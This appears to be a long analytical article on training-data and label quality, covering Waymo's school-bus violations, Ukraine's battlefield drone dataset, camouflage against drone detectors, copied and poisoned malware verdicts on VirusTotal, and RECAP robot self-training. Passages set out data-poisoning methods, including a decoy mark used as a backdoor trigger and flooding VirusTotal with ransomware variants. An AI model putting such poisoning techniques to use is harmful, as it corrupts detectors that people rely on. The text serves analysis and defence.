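The district's counts are weak evidence of improvement. On 20 November the cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. Over the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays, the total rose from 19 to 24. If school was in session for six of those weeks, the old rate would have produced about nine violations instead of five. By this rough estimate, if the rate had not changed, there would still be a little more than a one in ten chance of seeing five or fewer. Koopman notes that Waymo had just expanded its service area in Austin, and if its cars were meeting more school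 buses, any improvement was larger than these totals suggest.

The comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Koopman compares 24 violations with a fleet of about 200 cars in Austin, which would be 12% of the fleet if each involved a different car, and estimates that about 1% of human drivers were caught. But a robotaxi may drive all day while most private cars are parked, so it probably meets many more school buses. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses for both groups. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of such encounters a week across the country, but did not give a number for Austin (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

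Koopman's other comparison is harder to dismiss. He quotes an Austin school police official who said that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Every Waymo car runs the same software, so a fault in one car is present in all of them until the company repairs it. Koopman concludes that Waymo should have kept its cars away from school buses that were loading or unloading until it had shown that the fault was gone. The district publishes the times and places of its stops, so Waymo could have done this without any new training data.

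### What Waymo has not made public

Waymo has not said whether it trained any software on the recordings from the parking lot, how it labelled them, who checked the labels, or whether it set some of the recordings aside for testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the district's buses contributed anything to the cars' later behaviour.

The test that the November software passed is also unknown. In its recall report, Waymo mentions only "successful validation" before the rollout, which could mean anything from replaying recorded encounters to simulating thousands of new ones. The size of the test matters because the fault rarely caused a violation. If one encounter in 300 had ended in a violation, a new version with the same fault would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 900 encounters without one. A test would therefore need at least that many encounters before a result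 of no violations was good evidence of a fix. If Waymo's figure of thousands of encounters a week is right, its fleet could supply that many within days, provided the company reliably detects its own violations.

NHTSA asked Waymo for every test related to the incidents, with its criteria and results, and for every relevant software change since March 2020. It also asked how Waymo detects stopped school buses, when a remote assistant may tell a car to proceed, and how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. Waymo's answers were due by 20 January 2026. The encounter counts would supply the denominator missing from Waymo's claims.

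### The investigations by December 2026

Another Waymo car passed a stopped Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports. The NTSB can't force companies to make changes, but they typically adopt its recommendations, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). When the NTSB opened the investigation, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report between January and March 2027.

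In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The problem therefore continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was on the road for about three months, and the period after the fix was much longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become less frequent.

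No one can calculate the rate from NHTSA's public summary, because it marks the total number of incidents as confidential. The summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Bus cameras produce citations only in districts that have installed them, so the absence of citations is better evidence of improvement in Austin than in cities without them.

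The recall query was still open when Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no remedy ready for this problem and had suspended freeway driving across the country. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. In the incident that prompted it, a car acted on an officer's directions, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

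## Ukraine's battlefield dataset for drones

Ukraine's army has far more drone footage than it can easily label. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, more than 9,000 of its drones are in the air, and they record many terabytes of footage every day. The Ministry of Defence has turned part of this footage into a training repository, which private companies use to teach drones to recognise targets. The army's own units supply the footage, so outsiders cannot upload data as they can on Hugging Face.

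### From the camera to a labelled frame

Most of the dataset comes from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, which combines live video with tools for planning and intelligence. *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment* describes two of its parts, Vezha and Avengers. Vezha is the video module, where several people can watch a drone's stream together and discuss what it shows. Avengers is AI software that searches the video for tanks and other enemy vehicles.

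Ukraine's battlefield dataset contains 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. To annotate a frame for training, someone marks the objects in it and names their types. The ministry keeps adding footage that it considers useful in combat.

These frames are a small selection. They come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's March 2026 statement *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* data. The detection software in DELTA processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, so if one flight produces about one stream, the whole dataset draws on less than a month's worth of flights. The ministry has not published the rule for choosing which flights to include.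 The number of flights is a better measure of the dataset's variety than the number of frames. With 50,000 flights, there would be an average of 100 frames from each, and 100 frames of the same parked tank are nearly identical.

Press reports disagree about whether the 5 million items are videos or frames. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which retells a New York Times article, reports more than five million videos, many of them raw, with thousands of labelled ones. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* retells the same article but refers to videos in its headline and frames in its text. At 30 frames per second, five million frames would make 46 hours of continuous video, while five million ten-second videos would last almost 14,000 hours. The difference matters to a company because it can't use raw video to train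 a detector to recognise tanks until someone labels it.

Other footage never reaches the dataset. Developers told Euromaidan Press that data is often scattered across separate databases and units. ThePrint describes what appears to be another archive, which began in 2022 as a screen showing commanders video from all nearby crews side by side. Its team started storing the video only after realising it could serve as a record of the war, and the archive then grew by five or six terabytes a day. Footage recorded for commanders shows what they needed to see, which is not necessarily what is useful for training a detector.

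### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine runs two platforms where companies can train models on such data. The first, Brave1 Dataroom, launched on 20 January 2026 (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*). Brave1 is the state's defence-technology cluster, and the Dataroom runs on software from the American company Palantir. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the first datasets show aerial targets, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers, so that companies can build drones to intercept them.

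Avengers Labs gives access to the 5 million frames. The government approved it as an experimental project on 12 March, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). The ministry announced access for Ukrainian companies on 10 August, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*. The number of Dataroom users given below comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

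| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened to companies | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Data | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets | 5 million annotated frames of ground and aerial targets, mostly from DELTA |
| Developed by | Several ministries and military bodies with Palantir | The ministry's team that built DELTA |
| Reported users | More than 100 Ukrainian companies (June 2026) | About 30 Ukrainian companies (November 2026) |

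Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs under an agreement of 24 August. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* technology names three British start-ups with pilot projects. One project uses "Ukrainian data" and buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at military bases. The government does not say which Ukrainian data the project uses, but images of tanks would be of little use for cable sensing. According to a defence source in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), Britain was also considering the data for decision support and target identification.

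By 25 September, the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Fakti.bg reports that companies pay nothing but must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army.

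### What the admission rules control

To use Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian company must not have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own businesses there, be under sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. It also needs an established role in defence. Sud.ua's *Кабмін запустив експеримент із розвитку військових технологій на основі штучного інтелекту*, a summary of the government resolution, lists three ways to show this: state defence contracts, official status as critical to the armed forces' needs, or an entry in the register of defence contractors. Foreign defence ministries can get access by treaty or separate agreement, unless their country is under EU arms restrictions or poses serious money-laundering risks. Access to Brave1 Dataroom requires a security check.

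All of these conditions concern who may use the data, so a company could meet every one of them and still train on a frame in which a tractor is labeled "tank". The cybersecurity assessment that DELTA passed does not rule out such errors either. An international company examined more than 160 security requirements over two months and found no deviations. Good security makes it harder for outsiders to alter labels, but it does not correct labels that were wrong from the start.

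The resolution forbids access that would let companies copy, extract or distribute the databases, so they train their models in a sandbox, an isolated computer system. This helps quality control because a correction in Avengers Labs can reach every user at once, whereas Roboflow's corrections could not reach the existing copies of the Udacity driving data. However, a company with restricted access to the footage may be unable to inspect the labels itself. If its detector keeps missing artillery, the company may not be able to tell whether the model is too small, there are too few examples, or somebody labelled howitzers as trucks.

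Russia opened a similar service in October 2026, and 40 companies had already registered, according to CNews' *Российским производителям БПЛА открыли доступ к военным данным для обучения ИИ* (2026). The service will check whether users' results are complete and follow a standard classification scheme. A shared scheme prevents the confusion that Hugging Face's staff found when submitters invented their own camera names. However, checking against the scheme would not detect a picture wrongly labelled "tank", because "tank" is a valid entry.

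### Who labels and who checks

A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data and training the model always take the most money and time. In his experience, label quality matters far more than model quality. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and credited his system's performance partly to training on "millions" of videos. The two views are compatible if those videos are well labelled, and Hipp seemed to imply that they were when he mentioned consistent, high-quality training. A third developer pointed out that spotting a Shahed at long range and following a small drone at 200 metres require different data, so a dataset's size isn't enough to judge whether it suits a given task.

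Labels are expensive because they take so much labor. If an annotator needs 30 seconds per frame, labeling 5 million frames would take one person about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

Neither the ministry nor its partners have published who labelled the data for Avengers Labs, whether a second person checked the labels, or how often the two disagreed. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, quotes Ruslan Prylypko of the volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka, who describes the material as carefully tagged and classified but does not say by whom. The company Label Your Data writes that its annotators were labelling drone footage from the war as early as March and April 2022, but does not name Avengers. DefenseScoop reported that the American company Enabled Intelligence offers labelled footage from Ukraine to buyers who want to avoid doing the labelling and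 validation themselves. There is little outside legal pressure to disclose more, since the EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

Publishing an error rate would take little work compared with labelling. If about 10% of the frames had faults, a random sample of 3,500 would usually measure the rate to within one percentage point. One person spending 30 seconds on each frame could check the sample in about 29 hours. For doubtful cases, the checker would need a better source than the frame itself, such as later footage of the same vehicle from closer up.

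The checker would also need a clear definition of each type. The ministry's March announcement shows four destroyed vehicles in the snow, each with a targeting marker. The picture may be only an illustration, but wrecks are hard to label. A detector trained on wrecks labelled "tank" would report burnt-out tanks as targets, while one trained to treat wrecks as background might miss a damaged tank that still works.

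A checker also cannot assume that footage from an army's own units is genuine. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* describes real drone footage to which someone had added a soldier with a Russian flag. Analysts noticed that the soldier was about three metres wide and vanished partway through. A Russian pro-war channel also accused a commander of hiding lost ground by sending superiors videos of flag plantings, and said that in one the soldier's feet did not touch the ground. These cases come from the Russian side, and there is no report of fake footage in DELTA, but they show that a unit may have its own reasons to submit something false. Because the maker of such a video wants to deceive a commander and doesn't care what a model learns from it, the video would be neither an honest mistake nor data poisoning in the strict sense.

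### What 70% could mean

The ministry states that the detection system trained on this dataset finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. It gives no false-alarm rate and does not explain how it measured the 70%.

Suppose the drones film 1,000 targets and the system finds 700. If it also raises 78 false alarms, nine in ten of its alerts are real. If it raises 6,300, only one in ten is. The system finds 70% of targets in both cases, but in the second, operators would soon stop paying attention to its alerts.

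The figure also depends on how the ministry counted the targets. If analysts marked 800 of 1,000 targets and the system found 560 of those, it would score 70%. If it found only 50 of the 200 that the analysts missed, its true rate would be 61%. Objects that are hard for people to see are often hard for a detector too, so the analysts' omissions probably make the system look better than it is.

Detection rates also depend on whether they are counted by target or by frame. A system with a 10% chance of spotting a tank in each frame would find it at least once in 12 frames about 72% of the time, if the chances were independent. An average can hide poor performance on one type of target, since a system that finds 90% of tanks and 50% of infantry scores 70% on an equal mixture.

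The test data could distort the result further. If the ministry held back random frames for testing, many would come from the same flights as the training frames and show the same vehicles from almost the same angle. The system's score would then be inflated by images nearly identical to those it was trained on. A fairer test would hold back whole flights, preferably the most recent ones.

The only published figure for false alarms comes from the head of a company that developed a model on the platform, who said that false signals during training were below 5%, according to Fakti.bg. If this means that fewer than one alert in 20 is false, the model is fairly reliable. If it means that the model detects a target in nearly 5% of empty frames, a drone filming an empty forest at 30 frames per second would raise nearly 90 false alarms a minute.

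According to UNIAN, a company can load its model into a drone's fire-control computer once the model has few enough false alarms and missed targets in the sandbox. If the same annotators labeled the sandbox test data and the training data, the test scores a model as correct when it repeats their mistakes, as in the steering example.

The ministry has also tested finished products. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial in which seven companies' guidance systems had to fly 2 kilometres, pick out a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without a pilot. Systems needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven did. A system that hits half the time would pass half the time, so a single pass is weak evidence, but six passes out of seven suggest that most of the systems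 hit more often than that. The trial is valuable because it doesn't rely on anyone's labels. As described, however, it measured hits on one kind of target and would not have shown whether a drone also attacks things it shouldn't. The ministry says that a person still makes the decision to strike.

### Striped trucks

An opponent can make a dataset less useful without altering it, by changing how its vehicles look. Around the end of May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian army trucks covered in white patterns, including the wheels and tyres. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both resemble the paint used on British warships in the First World War to confuse submarine crews.

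Todd Humphreys, a machine vision researcher at the University of Texas, explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that dazzle paint puts trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the detector was trained on. A detector usually reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the paint lowers the confidence for a truck from 0.9 to 0.3, the drone reports nothing, although a person looking at the same picture would see the truck at once. In the laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), Humphreys links this to brittleness, the tendency of vision models to depend on a few very specific features.

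From about August 2023, Russia laid old tyres on the wings of its bombers, and a US military technology chief later confirmed that this made it hard for many vision models to recognise an aircraft from above. Vehicles also change for reasons other than fooling a camera. CEPA notes that a system trained on older footage may no longer recognise a tank once its crew has added cages and improvised armour to stop explosives.

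Nobody has published how often striped trucks escape detection. The effect depends on the sensors, the algorithms, and whether the paint also hides heat, according to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Newdick thinks the pattern may barely show up on infrared cameras. The stripes make the trucks more conspicuous to people, so the paint makes sense only against software-based detection.

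Experts interviewed by Chapple in *Zebra Trucks* expect any vivid pattern painted on Russian trucks to have a short useful life. Humphreys estimates that a detector would need thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint. The slower steps are filming enough painted trucks and, for foreign companies, waiting out the release delay, since labelling 5,000 images at 30 seconds each takes about 42 hours.

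If there were 5,000 new examples, they would make up only 0.1% of the dataset. As with the "!Imperio" episodes, this need not matter, because few other objects on a battlefield have white stripes from roof to tyres. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to hunt for the pattern. But a detector that relied on stripes alone would be dangerous, because it might report a civilian van with a striped tarpaulin.

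A developer can also lose the new examples by labelling only what the existing detector finds. Suppose half of 1,000 filmed trucks have stripes, and the detector finds 70% of the plain ones and 20% of the striped ones. Annotators who look only at its detections will label 350 plain trucks and 100 striped ones, so the striped share falls from 50% to 22%. If any frames showing the 400 unlabelled striped trucks enter the training data, the detector learns to treat striped trucks as background, as the Udacity labels would have taught a car to treat pedestrians. The ministry has not said whether its annotators work this way.

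### Camouflage, decoys and poisoning

Camouflage is meant to defeat an existing detector, whereas data poisoning corrupts the training of the next one. A frame of a striped truck labeled "truck" is accurate, and the developer should add more like it. A filter that discarded unusual-looking vehicles as suspicious would make the next detector more vulnerable to Russian camouflage.

Decoys affect the labels more directly. If a drone films a wooden howitzer and an annotator marks it as artillery, the dataset gains a false label, although the crew and the annotator both acted honestly. If the same frame were labelled "decoy", it would help a detector to tell wooden guns from real ones. A thermal image might reveal the decoy, since a wooden gun has no barrel heated by firing, but a real gun that has not fired for hours may look just as cold.

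An army could go further and stage scenes for the drones to film. For instance, it could paint the same mark on hundreds of decoys, wait until annotators had labelled them as decoys, and then paint the mark on real guns. This would be data poisoning, with the mark as a backdoor trigger. No one has reported such an attempt. Neither admission rules nor a record of which unit supplied each video would stop it, because the units that filmed the decoys would be trustworthy and their footage genuine.

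## False malware samples on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have dozens of antivirus engines check whether it is malicious. In 2016 it received about 1.2 million files a day, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. Unlike Ukraine's ministry, which gets its footage from its own army, VirusTotal takes files from strangers, and its labels come from other companies' software.

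Antivirus programs can, without asking anyone, delete or quarantine a file they judge malicious, so a false alarm can disable software that a business depends on. Small software publishers have particular trouble with false alarms because, according to VirusTotal (2018), they seldom have staff to handle them and antivirus companies may be slow to reply.

Antivirus companies build their detectors partly from what VirusTotal collects. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service shares each result with the companies whose engines took part, and they use it to improve their systems. It doesn't give an overall label of malicious or clean. Researchers who need one usually count how many engines flag the file, but *Maat* (2020) found no standard procedure for this, and the best threshold can shift when VirusTotal changes its engines. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010),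 published on WeLiveSecurity by the antivirus company ESET, mentions a product test that accepted a sample as malicious if at least four engines flagged it.

### Kaspersky's harmless files

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file and asked Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal, and some months later more than 20 engines flagged it.

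Kaspersky repeated the test with more files for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. According to the company's account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, Kaspersky staff created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. News reports often mention only those ten, but Kaspersky Lab (2015) confirmed that it created 20.

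The ten files without a false detection were a useful control, because if other engines had flagged them too, the cause would have been something in the files rather than Kaspersky's verdict. However, Kaspersky's account gives no detection count for these files, and its "up to 14" for the other ten is a maximum. ESET's researchers pointed out that several companies flagged only one or two of those ten, and that one company's online scanner labelled them all just "suspicious". Kaspersky itself attributed some of the detections to aggressive heuristics, which are rules of thumb that flag a file because it looks unusual.

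The false labels may also have affected how antivirus programs classified files beyond the ten. ESET's researchers cite a report that at least two antivirus programs later flagged a simple "hello world" program made with the same compiler and settings. If the test caused this, those detectors had learned to treat traces of the compiler as signs of malware.

Kaspersky blamed the magazines' product tests for the copying. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of samples, far too many to check, so the testers relied on the verdicts of several engines. A company therefore lost points for correctly passing a clean file if its competitors had flagged it. ESET replied that companies should validate each sample regardless of how the tests were scored.

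Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test without adding false detections. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent testing laboratories two slightly modified clean files and told them the files were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at once, and a week later half of all the products did. Sharov was recalling an experiment from more than three years earlier, and some products may have reacted to the modifications themselves.

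### A wrong name that spread

The names that engines give a file are better evidence of copying than the number of detections. *Automated false positives*, by another antivirus company, Panda Security, traces one case date by date. In March 2010 Panda published a harmless file that its own engine flagged on purpose, so that customers could check their connection to Panda's servers.

On 20 March, Kaspersky's engine began identifying the file as Bredolab, an unrelated malware family. By mid-May, 22 more engines on Panda's list had flagged the file, and 14 of them called it Bredolab. The full names used by Kaspersky, Fortinet and CAT-QuickHeal all included the letters "djl". Engines making independent mistakes would probably not have chosen the same wrong family, let alone the same three letters.

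Some of the 22 engines belong to the same company, so there were fewer than 22 separate decisions. Even so, Kaspersky had started a chain of copied detections like the one it had demonstrated to journalists two months earlier. It removed its own detection by early June, but this did not remove the copies from other engines. By then, a company comparing its verdict with the others would have found that many agreed.

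### Ten verdicts from one engine

In these cases, one program used another's output as a label, as also happens when one AI model labels training data for another. The harm is easy to underestimate because a copied verdict looks the same as an independent one.

Suppose people upload 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. An engine that does its own analysis flags 90% of the malicious files and 5% of the clean ones, producing 90 correct detections and 45 false alarms. A developer who wants better labels consults ten engines and labels a file malicious if at least four flag it.

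| Source of the verdicts | Malicious files labelled malicious (of 100) | Clean files labelled malicious (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One engine | 90 | 45 |
| Ten engines that judge independently | 100 | About 1 |
| One engine and nine that copy it | 90 | 45 |

Independent engines nearly eliminate both kinds of error, since four of them rarely flag the same clean file. Engines that copy another engine's verdicts add no information. If all ten engines flag a file, the chance that it is clean is about 1 in 400 billion when they are independent and 1 in 3 when nine of them copy the tenth.

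Copying by only a few engines can still produce wrong labels. If three engines copy a fourth and the other six are independent, each false alarm by the fourth produces four detections, which meets the threshold of four. Raising the threshold to five would still leave about 12 of the 45 clean files mislabelled, because at least one of the six independent engines would also flag them by chance.

Real engines fall between the two extremes. Antivirus companies license each other's engines and exchange samples, so their errors overlap even when none copies another's verdicts. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) cites research showing that correct labels require several independent engines, and that some engines are more accurate than others. It also describes a method that gives more weight to consistent engines. If consistency means agreeing with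 the other engines, this method would give more weight to those that copy.

### Legitimate programs with malicious code added

A submitter can also cause false alarms even when no engine misjudges the uploaded file. *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, by Kaspersky's co-founder Eugene Kaspersky (2015), describes how this happened to the company in 2012. For several months, someone uploaded altered copies of three legitimate programs: the Steam gaming client, the game centre of the Russian company Mail.ru, and the Chinese messaging program QQ. The copies contained malicious code, placed where automatic systems would look for it. Kaspersky's systems reasonably judged the copies malicious and stored them. In November the real owners released new versions that closely resembled the stored copies, and Kaspersky's products flagged them as malicious.

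Kaspersky already tested its updates before release. *Fighting false positives* (Kaspersky, 2012), published five months before the incident, describes an automatic system that had put updates through several levels of tests every hour since 2004. The tests probably missed these errors because the new versions of the programs did not yet exist when the company added the detections. A trusted test set of clean software has to be kept up to date, but it still can't include versions that don't exist yet.

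*Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, an August 2015 Reuters story carried by iTnews, reports other companies' accounts of the same trouble. In March 2013 many customers called Microsoft to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's anti-malware research, took about six hours to find that someone had added malicious code to a very similar file. His team later found thousands of good files altered in this way. AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, until early 2013. Avast found a large range of altered network drivers.

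The main claim in the Reuters story was that Kaspersky Lab was behind such attacks. Two anonymous former employees said that the company had tried for more than ten years, most intensively between 2009 and 2013, to trick competitors' software, including that of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files as malware. They said that staff studied the rivals' software to learn how to fool it, and that Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that he thought were copying his product.

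Kaspersky Lab denied ever running a secret campaign of this kind and called such actions "unethical, dishonest and illegal". It described the 2010 test, which it had made public itself, as a one-time experiment with harmless files. After a second Reuters story about leaked emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine.

The attacks are well documented, since Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky all described them, but the evidence about who carried them out is much weaker. The former employees declined to give a detailed account of any specific attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Sharov, who as a competitor had little reason to protect the company, also doubted the story. The 2010 test shows that Kaspersky knew how easily false labels spread, but everyone who had read about the test knew this too. When leading antivirus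 companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013, they discussed whether a rival or a malware author was responsible but reached no conclusion.

### Ransomware that did not run

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, records another case, from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to PromptRiskDB's summary, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, submitters had uploaded many samples of this family within a short time.

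The samples shared 74% to 98% of their code and all had the same compile time, which suggested a single origin. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the variants did not always run but still counted as members of the family. A copy of MITRE's case file hosted by Hack Liberty reports that several vendors classified the files as ransomware even though most would not run.

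The case file describes this as poisoning of the models that identify the family, but it doesn't report measurements of any model before and after. It also doesn't establish who uploaded the files or why. The labels were partly accurate because the files derived from ransomware, but any files that couldn't run were harmless.

Training on all the variants would in effect count one original many times, as would training a drone on 100 frames of the same parked tank. The detector might then learn features of the broken variants and become worse at recognising working members of the family, or it might flag harmless files that share those features. Running each sample on an isolated computer would identify many of the broken ones, but some working malware stays inactive when it detects that it is being observed, so the test could mistake it for broken.

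### Changes since 2013

The companies first responded by checking incoming files more carefully. AVG set up special filters and improved its engine, after which the waves of bad samples stopped. Kaspersky changed its detection algorithms. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false alarms were much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

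In 2016, VirusTotal began requiring companies that scan files to contribute their own engines to the public site if they want to receive the other engines' verdicts through the paid service (*Maintaining a healthy community*). New engines need a certificate or independent reviews. In the same document, VirusTotal reminds companies not to copy each other's detections without examining the files themselves.

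Three months later the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, published *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services* (2016). The recommendations advised services like VirusTotal to require certification tests that did not use the service's own samples. Otherwise an engine that had copied the verdicts on those samples could pass without being able to recognise anything new.

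These rules apply to companies that receive data, but anyone can still upload a file. They also provide no way to tell whether a company examined a file before adopting a verdict. VirusTotal investigates reports of abuse and can end a company's access, but someone has to notice the copied verdicts first.

VirusTotal's new price list, announced in October 2025, leaves out security vendors that contribute no detections (VirusTotal, 2025). Companies that contribute an engine can receive a free feed of "blindspots", presumably files that other engines flag and theirs misses. The feed helps companies that analyse the files, but it would also help a company that only wants to copy other engines' detections. In the same month, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear beside model files and datasets on Hugging Face. A robotics developer can use these results to spot malicious code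 in a download, but not a false task description.

Attackers have also tried to make malware look safe. SC Media's *Malware campaign uses VirusTotal manipulation, legitimate news sites to gain reputation* reports that in 2026 the security company Check Point found suspected fake accounts voting for malicious files on VirusTotal and leaving comments that called the files safe. Few engines flagged the files, and Check Point warned that detectors based on reputation might therefore let them through. As with copied verdicts, the number of votes from a group of fake accounts is a poor measure of how many people examined the file.

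VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (October 2026) shows the value of testing malware-detection rules against clean files. The first version of a rule for finding malware that imitates Windows system programs matched 19 of 43 clean files, because VirusTotal's test computers recorded one of those programs starting in a way its staff had not expected. VirusTotal removed that program from the rule. Another rule, for malware that reads passwords saved in browsers, matched none of 324 clean files. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%, or 9,000 false alarms in a million clean files.

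## Training data produced by other machines

On VirusTotal, one company's program sometimes supplied the labels used to train another company's program. Developers of robots and language models also train their systems on model output, usually on purpose, because human demonstrations and labels are slow and expensive to make. This output may be a robot's own attempts at a task, labels that a model writes for existing recordings, or text from one language model that is used to train another.

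### How RECAP learns from a robot's attempts

A policy that imitates everything in its training data also imitates the failures, so a robot can't improve by simply retraining on whatever it did yesterday. RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, keeps the failures but marks which actions were good. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe these steps:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations of the task.
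2. Let the robot attempt the task many times. A person records whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts an expert takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, which adds human corrections to the data.
3. Train a second network, the value function, on everything collected so far. It estimates from the camera images how far the robot is from finishing.
4. Use the value function to mark each action as positive or negative.
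5. Retrain the policy on all the data, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to the written instruction. When the robot is working, the instruction contains the positive mark.

The value function learns from a simple reward: −1 for every step, 0 for the last step of a successful attempt, and a large penalty for the last step of a failed one. The value V of a situation is the expected sum of the rewards from there to the end. If failure is unlikely, V = −400 means that the robot needs about 400 more steps. An action's advantage is

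A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(after those steps) − V(now).

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and V is −400. If V rises to −330 after 50 steps (one second), then A = −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, and the robot is ahead of schedule. If the shirt slips and V drops to −420 instead, then A = −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

An action counts as positive if A exceeds a threshold, which Amin and colleagues generally set so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts is positive. A positive mark therefore only means that an action compared well with the robot's other actions. If every attempt were poor, about 40% of the data would still be marked positive.

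Human corrections get a positive mark whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts make good corrections, but they also note that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Applying the rule requires a record of whether a person or the policy was in control at each moment, and LeRobot's standard metadata do not include one.

The team collected a modest amount of new data. For making espresso, it recorded 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. For assembling cardboard boxes, it ran two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. For folding T-shirts and shorts, it ran two rounds, each with 300 autonomous attempts and none with corrections. To keep errors from accumulating, the team retrained both networks in each round from the general pretrained models rather than from the previous round's versions.

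On making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it had with the policy from step 1 and failed about half as often. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter folding test, which counted a shirt with its collar facing down as a failure, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Box assembly became slower after the first round and reached twice its original rate only after the second, so a developer who stopped after one round might have concluded that the new data was harmful.

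### When the value function is wrong

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) got no benefit from a simplified version of RECAP. Their simulated SO-101 arm had to move a chess king between two named squares. A policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded in 29.9% of 1,000 trials. Adding 1,000 of the robot's own attempts, marked by a value function, gave 30.0%. Marking each attempt by its true outcome, which the simulator recorded, gave 29.8%, so errors in the value function can't fully explain the lack of benefit. The simplified version left out RECAP's pretraining with marks and, in a separate test, replaced the human corrections with a scripted program.

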